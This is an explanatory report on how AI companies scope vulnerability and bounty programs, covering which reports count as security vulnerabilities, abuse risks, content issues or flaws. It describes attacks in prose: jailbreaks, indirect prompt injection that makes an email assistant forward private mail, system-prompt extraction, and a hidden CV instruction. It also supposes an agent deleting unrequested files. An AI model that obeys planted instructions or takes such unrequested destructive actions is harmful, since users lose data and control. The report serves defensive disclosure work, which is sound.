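# Scope in AI vulnerability reporting: which AI problems companies accept, and why researchers find the rules unclear

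## How companies receive reports of security problems

Software companies find many of the weaknesses in their products themselves, but independent researchers, academics, customers and hobbyists who probe websites find others. A vulnerability disclosure program is a company's published channel for reports from these outsiders, along with the rules for using it. The rules include a scope, which lists the products and kinds of problem the company will accept reports about. Makers of AI products adopted this procedure from ordinary software, where reports follow a fairly standard process.

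### The course of an ordinary report

As of February 2025, the rules of Google's main reward program included the example of a flaw on a google.com site that lets an outsider obtain a user's saved address. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled many such cases, describes six phases in dealing with a flaw like this: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

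The researcher who discovers the flaw has to prove it without harming anyone. Google asks researchers to test only against their own accounts, so the natural proof is to use one test account to read the address stored in another. The researcher then submits the report through a web form. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drafted for federal agencies, lists what a useful report contains, including where the flaw is, what damage it could do, and the steps that reproduce it.

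The company then triages the report, which means someone (at Google, a security engineer) checks whether the flaw is real and whether the program covers it, judges how serious it is, and finds the team that owns the code. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and the cyber authorities of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, recommends a first reply within a fixed time, such as two to three business days. It also recommends keeping these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue them.

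Google expects a report to include a valid attack scenario, which explains how someone could use the flaw to do harm. It judges the impact the researcher has demonstrated rather than hypothetical impact. Reports about exposed API keys, the credentials one program uses to call another, often don't meet these requirements.

Severity affects how soon a company fixes a flaw and, if the program pays, how much the researcher earns. Google uses a table that sets the reward by the kind of flaw and the sensitivity of the site. The saved-address flaw counts as a leak of personal information on a normal Google application, which pays $13,337. The same leak would pay $31,337 on the most sensitive domains and $500 on a low-priority site. In another of Google's examples, an outsider can learn only how many messages a user sent in the past day. The reward is $7,500 because the harm is minor, even though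 the site is more sensitive than in the address case. A report that includes a proposed patch and an analysis of the root cause earns 50% more, and a poor report earns 50% less. Only the first person to report a flaw gets a reward.

The company then fixes the code. CISA and its partners advise showing the fix to the researcher, who can check that it works, and searching the product for other instances of the same mistake. A fix to a website takes effect when the company installs it on its own servers, but software on a customer's machine stays vulnerable until the customer updates it. CERT/CC's last phase, deployment, covers these updates.

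The researcher and the company then usually agree on publication. For a flaw in a product, the company should obtain a CVE identifier, a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalog, and issue an advisory that names the affected versions, the severity, the remedy and, with permission, the researcher. Researchers' say over timing varies. Google asks for reasonable advance notice and usually pays nothing to people who publish before it has had a chance to fix the flaw. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was stricter in its first bounty program. *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (Pringle, 2023) reported that researchers had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team released them. The 2026 joint guide warns against any blanket confidentiality agreement and against silent fixes, which vendors leave out of their release notes.

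A report is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how this failed to happen at CISA itself in May 2026. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, had found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the leak when a journalist called. CISA ran a disclosure platform, but it was meant for vulnerabilities that affect the wider community, and no published rule covered where to report a problem like this one in CISA's own systems. CISA later conceded that it had not defined its reporting channels well.

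### Payment, scope and legal protection

A bug bounty is a vulnerability disclosure program that pays for valid reports, but many programs pay nothing. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required US civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy and left bounties optional. CISA noted that money can attract people who would not otherwise look, but may also bring in more low-quality reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) puts security contacts in a separate category from both kinds of program. A security contact is often just an email address with a few lines of text.

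An organization can also accept a wide range of reports but pay bounties for only some of the valid ones. CISA's template has optional wording for agencies that pay for flaws in only some of their systems. "Out of scope" may therefore mean either that a company does not want a report or only that it will not pay for it.

A scope statement usually begins with the systems that researchers may test. The example in CISA's template includes every address under one made-up government domain and four named hosts under another, and excludes everything else. It also excludes systems that belong to the agency's vendors, because an agency cannot authorize tests on systems it does not own. Under the template, researchers who are unsure whether a system is in scope are expected to ask the agency before they start. Google's scope is broader. In principle it includes any Google web service that handles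 reasonably sensitive user data, but it excludes sites run by partners, and Google usually pays nothing for bugs in companies it bought within the past six months.

The statement also covers which kinds of problem qualify, and this takes judgment. Google's general test is whether a design or implementation issue "substantially affects the confidentiality or integrity of user data". Its list of reports that usually earn no money is longer than its list of those that do. The unpaid list includes tricks that only log a user out, bugs that need the victim to do something exceedingly unlikely, and pages that reveal a software version number. It also includes some behavior that Google knows is imperfect but keeps on purpose. For example, some Google addresses forward visitors to other websites. A fraudster could exploit this, but Google considers a small number of well-monitored redirects worth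 the risk.

The joint guide of 2026 recommends that companies set the widest scope they can for testing, because attackers ignore arbitrary boundaries. Companies still have to choose which problems to accept, since somebody has to read every report, and a company that invites reports of everything tells researchers very little about what it will act on.

Scope also affects researchers' legal risk, because testing a system without permission can expose them to claims under anti-hacking laws, in the United States chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In sample wording from CISA and its partners, the company promises to treat good-faith research as authorized, to work with the researcher on the problem, not to recommend or pursue legal action, and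 to make its authorization known if a third party sues.

The promise binds only the company that makes it and protects only work that the policy covers. The template forbids deceiving staff and attacks that knock a service offline, and it requires a researcher who finds personal data to stop at once and notify the agency. A researcher who misreads the scope can therefore lose this protection as well as a reward. CISA lists fear of legal reprisal among the reasons people never report flaws they find in government systems.

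### Language models and the ways they go wrong

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, one small piece at a time. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT around these models. The company usually puts a system prompt before the conversation. This text sets out the assistant's task and limits, and the user normally does not see it. For example, an airline's assistant might have instructions to discuss only flights and bookings. Google (2023) also calls the system prompt a "preamble" in its criteria for AI reports. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, such as changing files or sending an email it has drafted.

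The model receives the system prompt, the user's message, and any document it reads for the user, all as text. Most of the problems that researchers report stem from this, and four terms come up repeatedly.

- A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Example: a user talks a chatbot into giving weapon-making instructions that it would normally refuse to give.
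- A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Example: a chatbot cites a court ruling that does not exist.
- Direct prompt injection consists of instructions that the user types in order to override the instructions the model was given. Example: a customer gets the airline's assistant to drop its limits and recite its system prompt.
- Indirect prompt injection consists of instructions that a third party plants in content the model reads for a user. Example: an email contains text aimed at the assistant that summarizes the inbox, and the assistant forwards private messages to the sender.

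The boundary between a jailbreak and a direct injection is blurred, since one typed message can both override the system prompt and draw out forbidden content. Jailbreaks and indirect injections differ in who is harmed. In the jailbreak above, the user gets what they wanted, and any victim is outside the conversation. Google describes both jailbreaks and hallucinations as content that people generate in their own session. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, has typed nothing unusual and may not notice the attack. The harm grows when the assistant is an agent, because the planted text can then lead it to take an action. OpenAI (2026) describes such a case as attacker text that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" into performing a harmful action or leaking the user's sensitive information.

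The indirect case is much like the saved-address flaw, because in both a stranger gets someone else's data. A hallucinated court ruling is very different, since nobody has broken into anything and there may be no attacker.

### From web bugs to AI problems

Google opened its bounty for web applications on November 1, 2010, and announced it in *Rewarding web application security research* (Evans, Mehta and colleagues, 2010). According to Prince's *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications* (2010), the program followed one for the Chrome browser earlier that year and had a top reward of $3,133.70. It covered ordinary web bugs, which security engineers had been classifying for years, but ten days later, in *Quick update on our vulnerability reward program* (2010), Google still had to clarify which types of issue and which services qualified. In the first week, its reviewers had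 paid for some bugs that fell outside the announced conditions.

OpenAI announced its security bounty on April 11, 2023, on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts such programs for many companies. Rewards ran from $200 to $20,000. OpenAI asked researchers to look for problems with logins, permissions and payments, among other things. Pringle noted that incorrect or malicious content from the model did not qualify. By March 2026 the program had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

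In August 2023, Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of vulnerabilities in AI systems. Google published its criteria for reports about generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, on October 26 of that year. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Google vice presidents Richardson and Hansen (2023) explained that the company was reconsidering how to categorize bugs because generative AI raised different concerns from traditional digital security, such as unfair bias and hallucination. They published the criteria so that anyone could see what was in scope.

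For two years Google handled many of these reports under its program for abuse risks, which roughly means features that work as built but can cause damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. In October 2025 it moved these reports into a separate AI program with a single set of rules and reward tables. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues, according to Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier*.

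On March 25, 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security bounty. The new program accepts reports of meaningful abuse and safety risks even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and the two triage teams may pass reports from one program to the other. A researcher who gets an odd result from ChatGPT now has to choose between the two programs, and there is a fair chance that neither covers it. General jailbreaks, for instance, are out of scope for both.

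## Security vulnerability, abuse risk, content issue and flaw

Whether a program accepts a report depends largely on how the company classifies the problem. AI companies mostly distinguish security vulnerabilities, abuse risks and content issues, though they do not all use these names or draw the boundaries in the same places. Some researchers prefer to start from a broader category, the flaw. Five invented reports show where the categories overlap:

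- Report A: a user gets a chatbot to give harmful instructions in the user's own session.
- Report B: an email with hidden instructions makes an assistant send the reader's mail to a stranger.
- Report C: an assistant reveals its system prompt.
- Report D: a chatbot states a falsehood about a real person.
- Report E: an agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch, and there is no attacker.

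### Security vulnerability

A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security rule, for example by reading data or taking actions without authorization. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the organizations that assign identifiers in the public vulnerability catalog, define the term in two parts. The first covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. A stranger who reads private data breaches its confidentiality, one who alters it breaches its integrity, and availability suffers when the owner can no longer access it. The second part is broader and covers any conditions or behavior that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

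Under the CVE Program's rules, behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. Examples of security impact are an attacker gaining access and a target becoming less available. The program also tells the organizations that assign CVE identifiers that they should generally accept a supplier's decision that its own product has a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) applies the same properties in its policy on CVE identifiers, which covers technical weaknesses that could reasonably threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software.

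In its guide for researchers, *What is a security vulnerability?*, Google does not define the term, noting that the industry already has dozens of definitions. It looks at whether the attack scenario in a report is something it would need to address. The same behavior can be a bug in one product and a feature in another. Letting outsiders upload files to a web server may be a serious weakness, but Google Drive exists so that people can upload files. A company may even sell the ability to run code with full control of a machine.

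Many of the actions that researchers report in AI assistants and agents are things the product is supposed to do. An email assistant is meant to send messages, for example, but sending one becomes a security problem when an unauthorized person decides what it says and who receives it.

### Abuse risk

Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines the term as a product feature that "can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform" when somebody uses it "in an unexpected manner". These risks arise when a feature has too few protections against malicious use.

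Google's non-AI example is a social network app that lets people import their contacts to see which of their friends already use it. The feature works as intended, and each lookup is harmless. But without a quota, a spammer can run enormous numbers of lookups and build a database of users to target.

Google distinguishes abuse risks from security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes it needs to fix. Abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so Google usually leaves the feature on and adds protections against misuse at scale. In the contacts app, it could set a quota on lookups that someone with a few hundred friends would never notice. A spammer could still look up some people, though far fewer. But if an outsider can read one user's saved address, that is a vulnerability, and Google has to stop outsiders from reading any.

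Engineers may still change the product in response to an abuse risk. When Google (2020) raised its top reward for abuse risks from $5,000 to $13,337, it explained that reports qualify if they lead to changes in the product's code, rather than the removal of individual pieces of abusive content. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, a technique for manipulating a Google Maps listing's rating with a flood of undetected fake reviews qualifies, but a report that one business probably has fake ratings does not.

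Google triages each report as a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue. Abuse reports go to specialists in its Trust & Safety team, who treat an attack as significant only if it can be scaled up or has consequences for privacy. A single case of spam or refund fraud is out of scope, and an attack that affects only the attacker's own experience of the product probably is too. Google warns that abuse reports may take longer to assess than researchers expect, because reviewers have to examine the existing defenses and work out what would motivate an abuser.

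### Content issue

A content issue is a harmful, false or forbidden model output that does not by itself breach anyone's data or account. As of March 2025, Google used the term for jailbreaks, hallucinations and output that appears to reproduce copyrighted work. It directed reports of all three to a separate channel.

The label does not measure severity. Instructions for making a weapon could do far more damage than a leaked home address, but the instructions are a content issue and the leak is a security vulnerability. The qualification "by itself" also matters, because the same words can do more harm when another system acts on them. A false score for a job application is only a wrong answer in a chat window, but if a recruiter's software uses a model to score applications, a false score can deny someone an interview, and a candidate who can manipulate the score can cheat the employer.

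At Google, whether a problem counts as a content issue now affects payment more than whether it counts as a vulnerability or an abuse risk. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that in October 2025 Google had a single panel decide both abuse and security rewards, and that the panel pays the highest amount either reward table allows. Google still wanted to hear about content issues, but through its products' feedback functions, because it did not consider a reward program the right format for them.

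### Flaw, hazard and incident

"Flaw" is the broadest category, and it comes from researchers who wanted one reporting form for every kind of AI problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behavior that make it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. This is close to the looser half of the CVE definition, except that the policy does not have to be about security. An implicit policy is an unwritten rule, such as the expectation that an agent will leave unrelated files alone. A flaw need not involve malicious intent or have harmed anyone yet.

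The paper defines three narrower terms:

- An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.
- A hazard is "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Safety engineers commonly use this term.
- A vulnerability is also "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". Security professionals commonly use this term for threats to software.

The definitions of hazard and vulnerability are worded nearly the same, and the only real difference is which profession uses the term. Taken literally, the definition of vulnerability does not require an attacker, so it is wider than the first half of the CVE definition, which requires that somebody be able to exploit the weakness. Longpre and colleagues instead draw the distinction in the opening questions of their form, about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent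 could use it.

### Sorting the five reports

The table uses the stricter half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which requires the weakness to be exploitable. It uses Google's definition of abuse risk and Longpre and colleagues' definition of flaw.

| Report | Security vulnerability | Abuse risk | Content issue | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful instructions | No | Possibly, if the method works at scale | Yes | Yes |
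| B: mail sent to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C: revealed system prompt | Only if the prompt contains sensitive information | No | If the prompt is harmless but confidential | Yes, if the company meant to hide it |
| D: falsehood about a person | No | Only if someone can cause it deliberately and at scale | Yes | Yes |
| E: deleted files | Only if an attacker could trigger it | No | No | Yes |

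In report A, the user gets text that the company wanted to withhold, but no access to anyone's data or account. Getting past a safeguard does not necessarily make this a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's rule for a similar situation in ordinary software, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific weakness. Report A is closer to an abuse risk if the method works reliably for anyone who tries it, because people could then use a question-answering feature to cause harm at scale. Google's exclusion of attacks that affect only the attacker's own experience is a reason not to classify it this way, although the people harmed by the instructions would be outside the conversation.

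Report B fits two categories, security vulnerability and abuse risk. It is a security vulnerability because a stranger obtains private mail, which is a loss of confidentiality. It also meets Google's definition of an abuse risk because the damage comes from an unexpected use of features that work as built, reading and sending mail. In March 2025, Google listed hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account among the problems its abuse program accepted, so classifying B as an abuse risk did not mean rejecting it. At a company with separate teams and payment tables, the choice could still affect who handles the report and what the researcher earns.

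How to classify Report C depends on what the system prompt contains. If the prompt only tells an airline's assistant to discuss flights and bookings, revealing it does little harm. If the developer also put a database password in the prompt, anyone who extracts it gets the password, and the report describes a vulnerability. Classification is harder when the prompt contains no secrets but tells the assistant to keep it confidential. The assistant has then produced forbidden output, which makes C a content issue and a flaw, but the researcher may struggle to show any damage. The researcher also may not know whether the company considers anything in the prompt sensitive.

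Report D is also a content issue, but unlike the victim in report A, the person harmed may never have used the chatbot. If that person loses a job because of the falsehood, an incident has also occurred. D becomes an abuse risk if someone has a reliable way to make the chatbot repeat a chosen falsehood to everyone who asks. That would resemble the Google Maps example, where Google wants reports of the technique rather than of one bad rating.

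Without further facts, Report E is the only report that fits none of the company categories. It is not a content issue, because the harm is an action rather than an output, and it is not abuse, because nobody misused a feature. The owner lost data, but no one exploited a weakness to cause the loss, so E is not a security vulnerability either. For Longpre and colleagues, E is a flaw and an incident, and the conditions that allowed it were a hazard before it happened. Their definition of vulnerability uses the same wording, so E could also qualify as a vulnerability.

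The classification of E could change if someone demonstrated that an outsider can provoke the same deletion. It could also depend on the product's default settings, since the CVE Program advises treating defaults as vulnerabilities when they produce surprising or poorly documented security behavior. If the agent came with permission to delete files already switched on, and the documentation did not mention this, E would arguably be a vulnerability even without an attacker. The CVE Program acknowledges that decisions about defaults require judgment and may attract more disputes than others.

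### Whether the cause should matter

These difficulties stem from a disagreement about whether AI problems need their own categories. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh describe two positions.

On the outcome view, whether a security property was lost matters more than how the failure happened. They compare an AI leak with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands into an ordinary website field and the database runs them. A command that leaks sensitive data exposes a vulnerability whether it worked on a database or a language model. A company that takes this view can add its AI products to its existing scope and keep the same tests. Reports A and D then fail those tests, and they differ from older reports in that people expect AI companies to do more to prevent harm. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker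 to stop it from correcting the grammar in abusive or false text.

On the separate-category view, AI failures differ in kind from ordinary software bugs, so disclosure rules should address them specifically. Attacks on a language model exploit its learned patterns or its ability to generate content, not a programmer's coding mistake. Some companies already direct reports about model behavior to a separate address. OpenAI argued that such problems are a poor fit for bug bounties because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues offer what they call a provocative simplification, in which software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists receive the AI ones. It is unclear how a data scientist would patch a model, except by something like retraining it.

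The outcome view handles reports B and C well because both depend on what leaked and to whom. It also matches how companies write their rules. Piao and colleagues found that companies accept AI problems most consistently when their rules describe the security goal at stake, such as keeping one customer out of another's data. Companies accept problems less consistently when the rules name an attack, such as jailbreak, or describe bad output, such as hallucination.

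However, the outcome does not show what a company can do about the problem. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues this in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model makes no such separation and only predicts what text comes next. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model may follow it as though the recruiter had written it. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He bases this on how current models process text and presents it as likely rather than proven.

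He recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. He endorses the rule that a model handling text from someone should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant in report B could still summarize the stranger's email but could not send mail while doing so.

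That remedy limits a feature without turning it off, much like the quota in the contacts app. Report B belongs in scope as a security vulnerability, but the company may therefore have to handle it the way Google handles abuse risks. A company that accepted only problems it could fix completely would have to reject B, even though a stranger has the user's mail.

The separate-category view explains this difficulty better, but categories named after AI techniques can group reports with very different consequences. Hidden text in an email might make an AI assistant write a strange summary or send the whole inbox to a criminal. Both are indirect prompt injections, so a rule that accepted or rejected all of them would treat a nuisance and a serious breach alike.

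Some organizations also question whether the fault usually lies in the model. NVIDIA, which has a stake in the question because it makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE identifiers should generally apply to applications and frameworks, not to models. In its view, statistical behaviors such as bias or the memorization of training data are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition, and developers must address them when designing the application. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the catalog, its AI working group similarly found that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The group was drafting guidance on when problems such as prompt injection should receive an identifier.

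In report B, this would place the fault in the software that let one assistant both read email from a stranger and send mail, which is consistent with David C's remedy. It helps less with reports A and D, where the model produces the objectionable text and the harm can occur without any other component acting on it.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalog of the kinds of mistake that produce vulnerabilities, already offers a compromise. It has an entry for software that fails to neutralize untrusted input when it builds a prompt for a language model. According to the entry's guidance, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections may have different root causes and need different entries. The catalog can therefore list AI mistakes, which helps the people who must correct them, without a new definition of a security vulnerability.

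Neither view settles what to do with report E. The outcome view favors accepting it because the files are gone whatever the cause, but the usual security test is whether someone gained access or control. A separate AI category would cover E only if the company defined it to include accidents. Longpre and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting every flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident, and sorting them afterwards. They expect this to miss fewer reports, though reporters would have to answer more structured questions. They also concede that defining a reportable flaw involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior that others may dispute.

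## Why AI behavior fits the usual tests for a security bug badly

Companies decide which reports about ordinary software to act on largely by five tests: nobody intended the behavior, it harms someone other than the reporter, the triager can reproduce it, an engineer can fix it with a specific change, and it lets an attacker do something they could not already do. The saved-address flaw on Google's site passes all five. Google never meant to show strangers the address, the victim is the account's owner, the same request should work every time, an engineer can correct the permission check, and the attacker had no right to the information.

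AI problems often fail at least one of these tests even when the harm is real. Piao and colleagues looked at the reasons companies gave for excluding AI problems, based on the 48 companies in their sample whose policies mentioned such problems.

| Reason for exclusion | Companies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana: "no measurable security impact" |
| Expected model behavior | 7 | Skyscanner: "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
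| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta: "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub: "a security/usability trade-off" |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | OpenAI: "cannot be fixed directly" |

The reasons correspond roughly to the five tests. The counts are small and come from published rules, so they don't show how often triagers reject reports for each reason.

### Whether anyone intended the behavior

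Ordinary software does what its programmers wrote, so a bug is usually a gap between what they wrote and what they meant. They don't have to publish what they meant for others to recognize a bug. For example, everyone agrees that an online shop should not show one customer's orders to another, even without a published policy.

Developers don't write a language model's answers themselves, and they know beforehand that some will be false or break their rules. A single bad answer is therefore both unwanted and expected. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a model had made up. No attacker was involved, but the incidents harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. The paper raises the question of whether such cases are an unfortunate result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem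 that the developer should investigate and disclose.

The paper mainly describes a bug bounty for OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400. To win money, a participant had to show that OLMo did not live up to its own documentation, so the organizers first had to write documentation specific enough for a report to contradict. Developers usually describe a model by its benchmark scores, which don't specify what the model is supposed to do. The organizers added statements of intent and deliberately made some of them too ambitious. According to these statements, OLMo was supposed to handle all common uses of a language model, and a separate filter called WildGuard was supposed to stop harmful ones.

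Even with written intentions, the judges had trouble deciding which outputs counted as harmful. Sometimes the answer depended on why the user was asking, because refusing would have been wrong if the user had a good reason. Some content, such as certain depictions of religious figures, is taboo in one culture and acceptable in another.

A company can fairly reply that a known error rate is a property of the product, and that a report of one more error adds no information. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar argument about attacks. They see little point in collecting reports that another model is vulnerable, because virtually all models are potentially vulnerable to the known types of attack. They would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice.

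That a behavior is expected is a good reason to turn down a report of one invented court ruling. It is a weaker reason if the company has never told users what to expect, because the triager then decides what "expected" means. A company can also foresee a behavior without intending it. Developers know that an email assistant may obey instructions hidden in a message, but no company wants its assistant to send a customer's mail to a stranger. For this test to work on AI products, companies would have to publish what each product should and should not do, as the DEF CON organizers did, and accept reports of systematic departures from those rules.

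### Whether it harms anyone else

Triagers have good reason to ignore most attacks that people can carry out only on themselves, because someone who finds a strange way to read their own messages has gained nothing. Researchers can show harm to somebody else without hurting anyone by using a second test account, as in the saved address example.

A triager may learn little from a chatbot session about who the problem will harm. Google's policy excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is true of the data involved, but the victims may be outside the conversation, as the lawyers' clients were in the court briefs case.

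Researchers also have no equivalent of the second test account for this kind of harm. They can show that a model produces dangerous instructions, but they cannot show that the instructions lead to an injury without causing one. A requirement to demonstrate impact is therefore much easier to meet for a data leak than for a content issue. Lack of demonstrable impact was the most common reason for exclusion, given by eight companies. Some of them may have had trivial outputs in mind, but their wording would also exclude serious harms that nobody can safely demonstrate.

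Microsoft drew a similar boundary before current chatbots existed. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's severity criteria for attacks on machine learning systems. The research behind it also covered accidental failures, but they limited the supplement to malicious behavior that would result in a security incident or the deployment of a fix. One entry describes outsiders using a poorly protected facial recognition service to build apps that harm people. Although the victims are third parties, the entry classifies this as abuse, to be handled by taking down accounts.

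The companies' strongest argument is that text causes harm only when somebody acts on it. A triager cannot predict what a reader will do, and the same answer about poisons may help a murderer or a worried parent. If a company paid for every output that could conceivably hurt someone, it would mostly be paying for hypothetical harms. Some companies allow exceptions. According to Piao and colleagues, Priceline reviews AI problems case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way".

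The argument is convincing for most content but not for the most dangerous kinds. For those, a company can decide in advance that the output itself is serious enough to investigate, without asking the researcher to identify a victim. OpenAI does something like this in its private bounty campaigns on biological risks. The test remains useful for assistants that read other people's data or act on a user's behalf, because the researcher can set up a second account and show the harm directly.

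### Whether the triager can reproduce it

A triager can reproduce most ordinary bugs by following the steps in the report. When that fails, the usual explanation is a missing step or a difference in settings. Some software faults are intermittent, but engineers can often find the cause by reading the code.

A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time because it usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from the likely options. The system may also have changed since the researcher tested it. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of online services often cannot see which version they are using, and that a problem may be impossible to reproduce after a fix. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, its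 programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues examined asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text field.

Triagers cannot easily confirm an AI vulnerability by studying the system instead of attacking it. *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that defenders of traditional software can determine whether a vulnerability is present without exploiting it. This seems less true of machine learning systems, and CSET recommends a greater effort to include working exploits in disclosures.

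One successful attempt is weak evidence because the researcher may have left out the failures. At DEF CON, the software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the cases that supported their claim. The judges initially rejected many reports for containing a single bad answer and no evidence of a systematic flaw. To keep people interested, they began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a demonstration of general failure. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer found the rejections and the end of the $50 payments frustrating, but he later produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350 in total.

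A company can instead set a minimum success rate. OpenAI, for example, requires attacks that hijack an agent through third-party text to work at least 50% of the time. Suppose a triager checks such a rule by trying the attack ten times and accepting the report if at least five attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the report passes. The table compares this chance with the chance of passing when a triager makes 100 attempts and requires at least 50 successes. The last column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 50 attempts.

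| True success rate | Passes with 10 attempts | Passes with 100 attempts | Attacker succeeds at least once in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost never | 99.5% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% | Almost certain |
| 60% | 83% | 98% | Almost certain |

Ten attempts are too few to enforce the rule accurately. An attack with a true success rate of 40% should fail, but it passes about 37% of the time. An attack with a true rate of 60% should pass, but it fails about 17% of the time. Two researchers with the same finding could get different decisions even if neither they nor the triagers made a mistake. Five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 81%, using a 95% confidence interval. More attempts would reduce these errors, and companies can automate the attempts for many attacks.

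The attack in the first row almost always fails the test, and more attempts do not help it pass. A triager who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no success at all. But the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate of each attempt, so at a rate of 10%, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If the attack is a planted email, the attacker does not need to try the same person twice, because sending it to 1,000 people would compromise about 100 of them.

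The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that the attack always works on one customer in ten, because of how that customer set up the assistant, and never works on the others. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen customer would then be no more likely to succeed than a single attempt, though the email to 1,000 people would still work on about 100. Failed attempts may also alert the victim or the company, which could block the attacker before the fiftieth attempt.

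There are good reasons to require a minimum success rate. Researchers know what evidence to collect, and triagers don't have to chase a strange answer that nobody will see again. A researcher with an unreliable attack can improve it before reporting it. But the success rate alone is a poor measure of danger. The minimum should be lower when attempts take little effort and are hard to notice, and when a single success does serious damage. An attack that empties an inbox one time in ten deserves attention, but a chatbot that is rude one time in ten probably does not. Companies could also ask researchers to report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and use a fixed percentage to decide which reports to pay for, not which to investigate.

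### Whether it has a discrete fix

When a company pays a bounty for an ordinary bug like the saved-address flaw, it gets a specific improvement. With an AI problem, it is less clear what the company would get. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what the equivalent of patching would be for AI systems. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes conversations with AI developers in which it was not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean.

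Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. The company can block that prompt, but the model still contains the information and tendencies that led it to answer, so a prompt with the same purpose but different wording may get past the block. The company can also train the model to refuse similar requests, but this may reduce the problem without removing it, and may make the model refuse some legitimate questions.

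Bieringer and colleagues explain that testing cannot settle whether such a fix has worked, because there are often dozens or even hundreds of methods for altering a model's input and far too many possible inputs to check them all. Some defenses are reliable on smaller models, but for most larger models researchers have found it hard even to evaluate a defense, which often leads to an arms race. A triager who retries the reported prompt and gets a refusal learns only that this prompt no longer works.

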